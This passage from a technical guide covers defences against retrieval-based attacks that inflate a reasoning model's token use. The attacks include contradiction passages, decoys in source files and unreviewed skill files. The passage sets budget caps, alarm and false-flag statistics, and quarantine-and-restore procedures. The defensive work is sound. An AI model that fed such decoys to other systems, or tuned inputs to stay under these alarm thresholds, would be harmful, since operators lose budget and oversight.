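A contradiction passage is the attack most likely to get through. The cap limits the extra reasoning it causes, but the fallback may return one of the conflicting figures, so the answer should link to its sources. The operator should send questions that depend on scattered clues to a different route, with a larger budget and a smaller set of trusted sites.

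**Repositories and skill files.** The coding agent normally makes ten calls with 400 output tokens each. With the prompt sizes and caching used earlier, a job costs 27 cents for input and 16 cents for output. The operator keeps the 2,000-token cap on each call and limits each job to 20 calls, 12,000 output tokens and $1.20. A job that reached both the call and token limits would cost about $1.11 with caching, and the $1.20 limit caps spending if caching fails.

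The $1.20 limit can also stop legitimate jobs. Without caching, a normal job would cost about $1.46, and the limit would halt it after eight of its ten calls. The log should record cached and uncached input separately so the operator can tell a cache fault from an attack.

Skill files did the most harm in the published tests, so the agent should load only versions that someone has reviewed. For other files, the application can replace old tool output in the history with short factual records. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues did this with two models, the agents completed 10 and 11 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, but only 2 of 12 when the application deleted the old output instead. On other tasks, keeping the full output raised the average cost by 21% to 36%.

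The operator rejects a reader model because the agent has to see the code it repairs. The operator also rejects a relevance filter because a function that looks unrelated may contain the fault. The most likely failure is that a decoy in a source file uses up the job's budget and leaves the repair unfinished. A large but legitimate change can reach the same limits. In both cases, the agent should save its changes, show which files it read and let the user approve a larger budget.

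### Tracing extra reasoning to a document

In the fitted FreshQA baseline, a request with 7,146 reasoning tokens is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on a log scale. If the software raises an alarm at that level, 10,000 clean requests produce two or three false alarms.

Requiring two alarms from the same source removes most false alarms. If each request retrieves one of 500 equally popular documents, the chance that at least one clean document gets two false alarms in 10,000 requests is about 0.6%. It rises to about 15% if each request retrieves five documents, because each alarm then counts against all five. A very popular document needs a higher threshold. If 2,000 of the requests retrieve the same document, that document alone has a 9% chance of two false alarms.

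A low cap changes this calculation, because no request can reach 7,146 tokens if the software stops it at 2,000. Reaching the cap then has to serve as the alarm, and about 2.6% of clean requests do so. With 20 requests per document, flagging a document after two alarms would wrongly flag about 47 of the 500 documents. Requiring five alarms in 20 requests would produce a false flag in only about one of every 15 batches of 500 documents, and a page that nearly always drives the model to the cap would still be caught within five or six requests.

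These figures assume that requests are independent, but questions about the same document often are not. A change over time is better evidence. If requests that retrieve a page averaged 500 tokens until Tuesday's edit and have reached the cap ever since, the edit is the most likely cause.

When a request retrieved several documents, the operator can look for the cause of the long reasoning by repeating the question with one document at a time. The test should use the stored copies, since a live page may have changed, and should run with the cap on and all tools switched off. Testing five documents three times each takes 15 runs and costs at most $2.12 if each document is as long as a FreshQA article. If no single document reproduces the long reasoning, the operator should test them in pairs, because the cause may be a conflict between two documents.

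### Quarantine, retest and restore

The application should first quarantine a flagged document by withholding it from the reasoning model and keeping a copy for testing. It also needs to delete stored answers based on the document and remove its text from open conversations and agent histories, where it could keep lengthening reasoning. A search for near-copies may find the same template in other pages.

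The retest runs several questions, several times each, on both the flagged version of the document and the last reviewed one. If both versions cause about the same amount of reasoning, the document is probably just difficult, and the operator can restore it with a higher baseline. If only the flagged version causes long reasoning, the operator restores the reviewed one, reviews any genuine updates separately and records the fingerprint of the rejected text.

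Quarantined documents need to be restored because an attacker may want them removed. Someone could add a decoy to a rival's product page, or to an accurate article they dislike, so that automatic quarantine keeps it out of the application's answers. For pages the operator doesn't control, the application can use the last clean copy and show its date, or have a non-reasoning model extract the facts it needs. A person should review any quarantine that lasts more than a day or two, starting with the documents that users request most.
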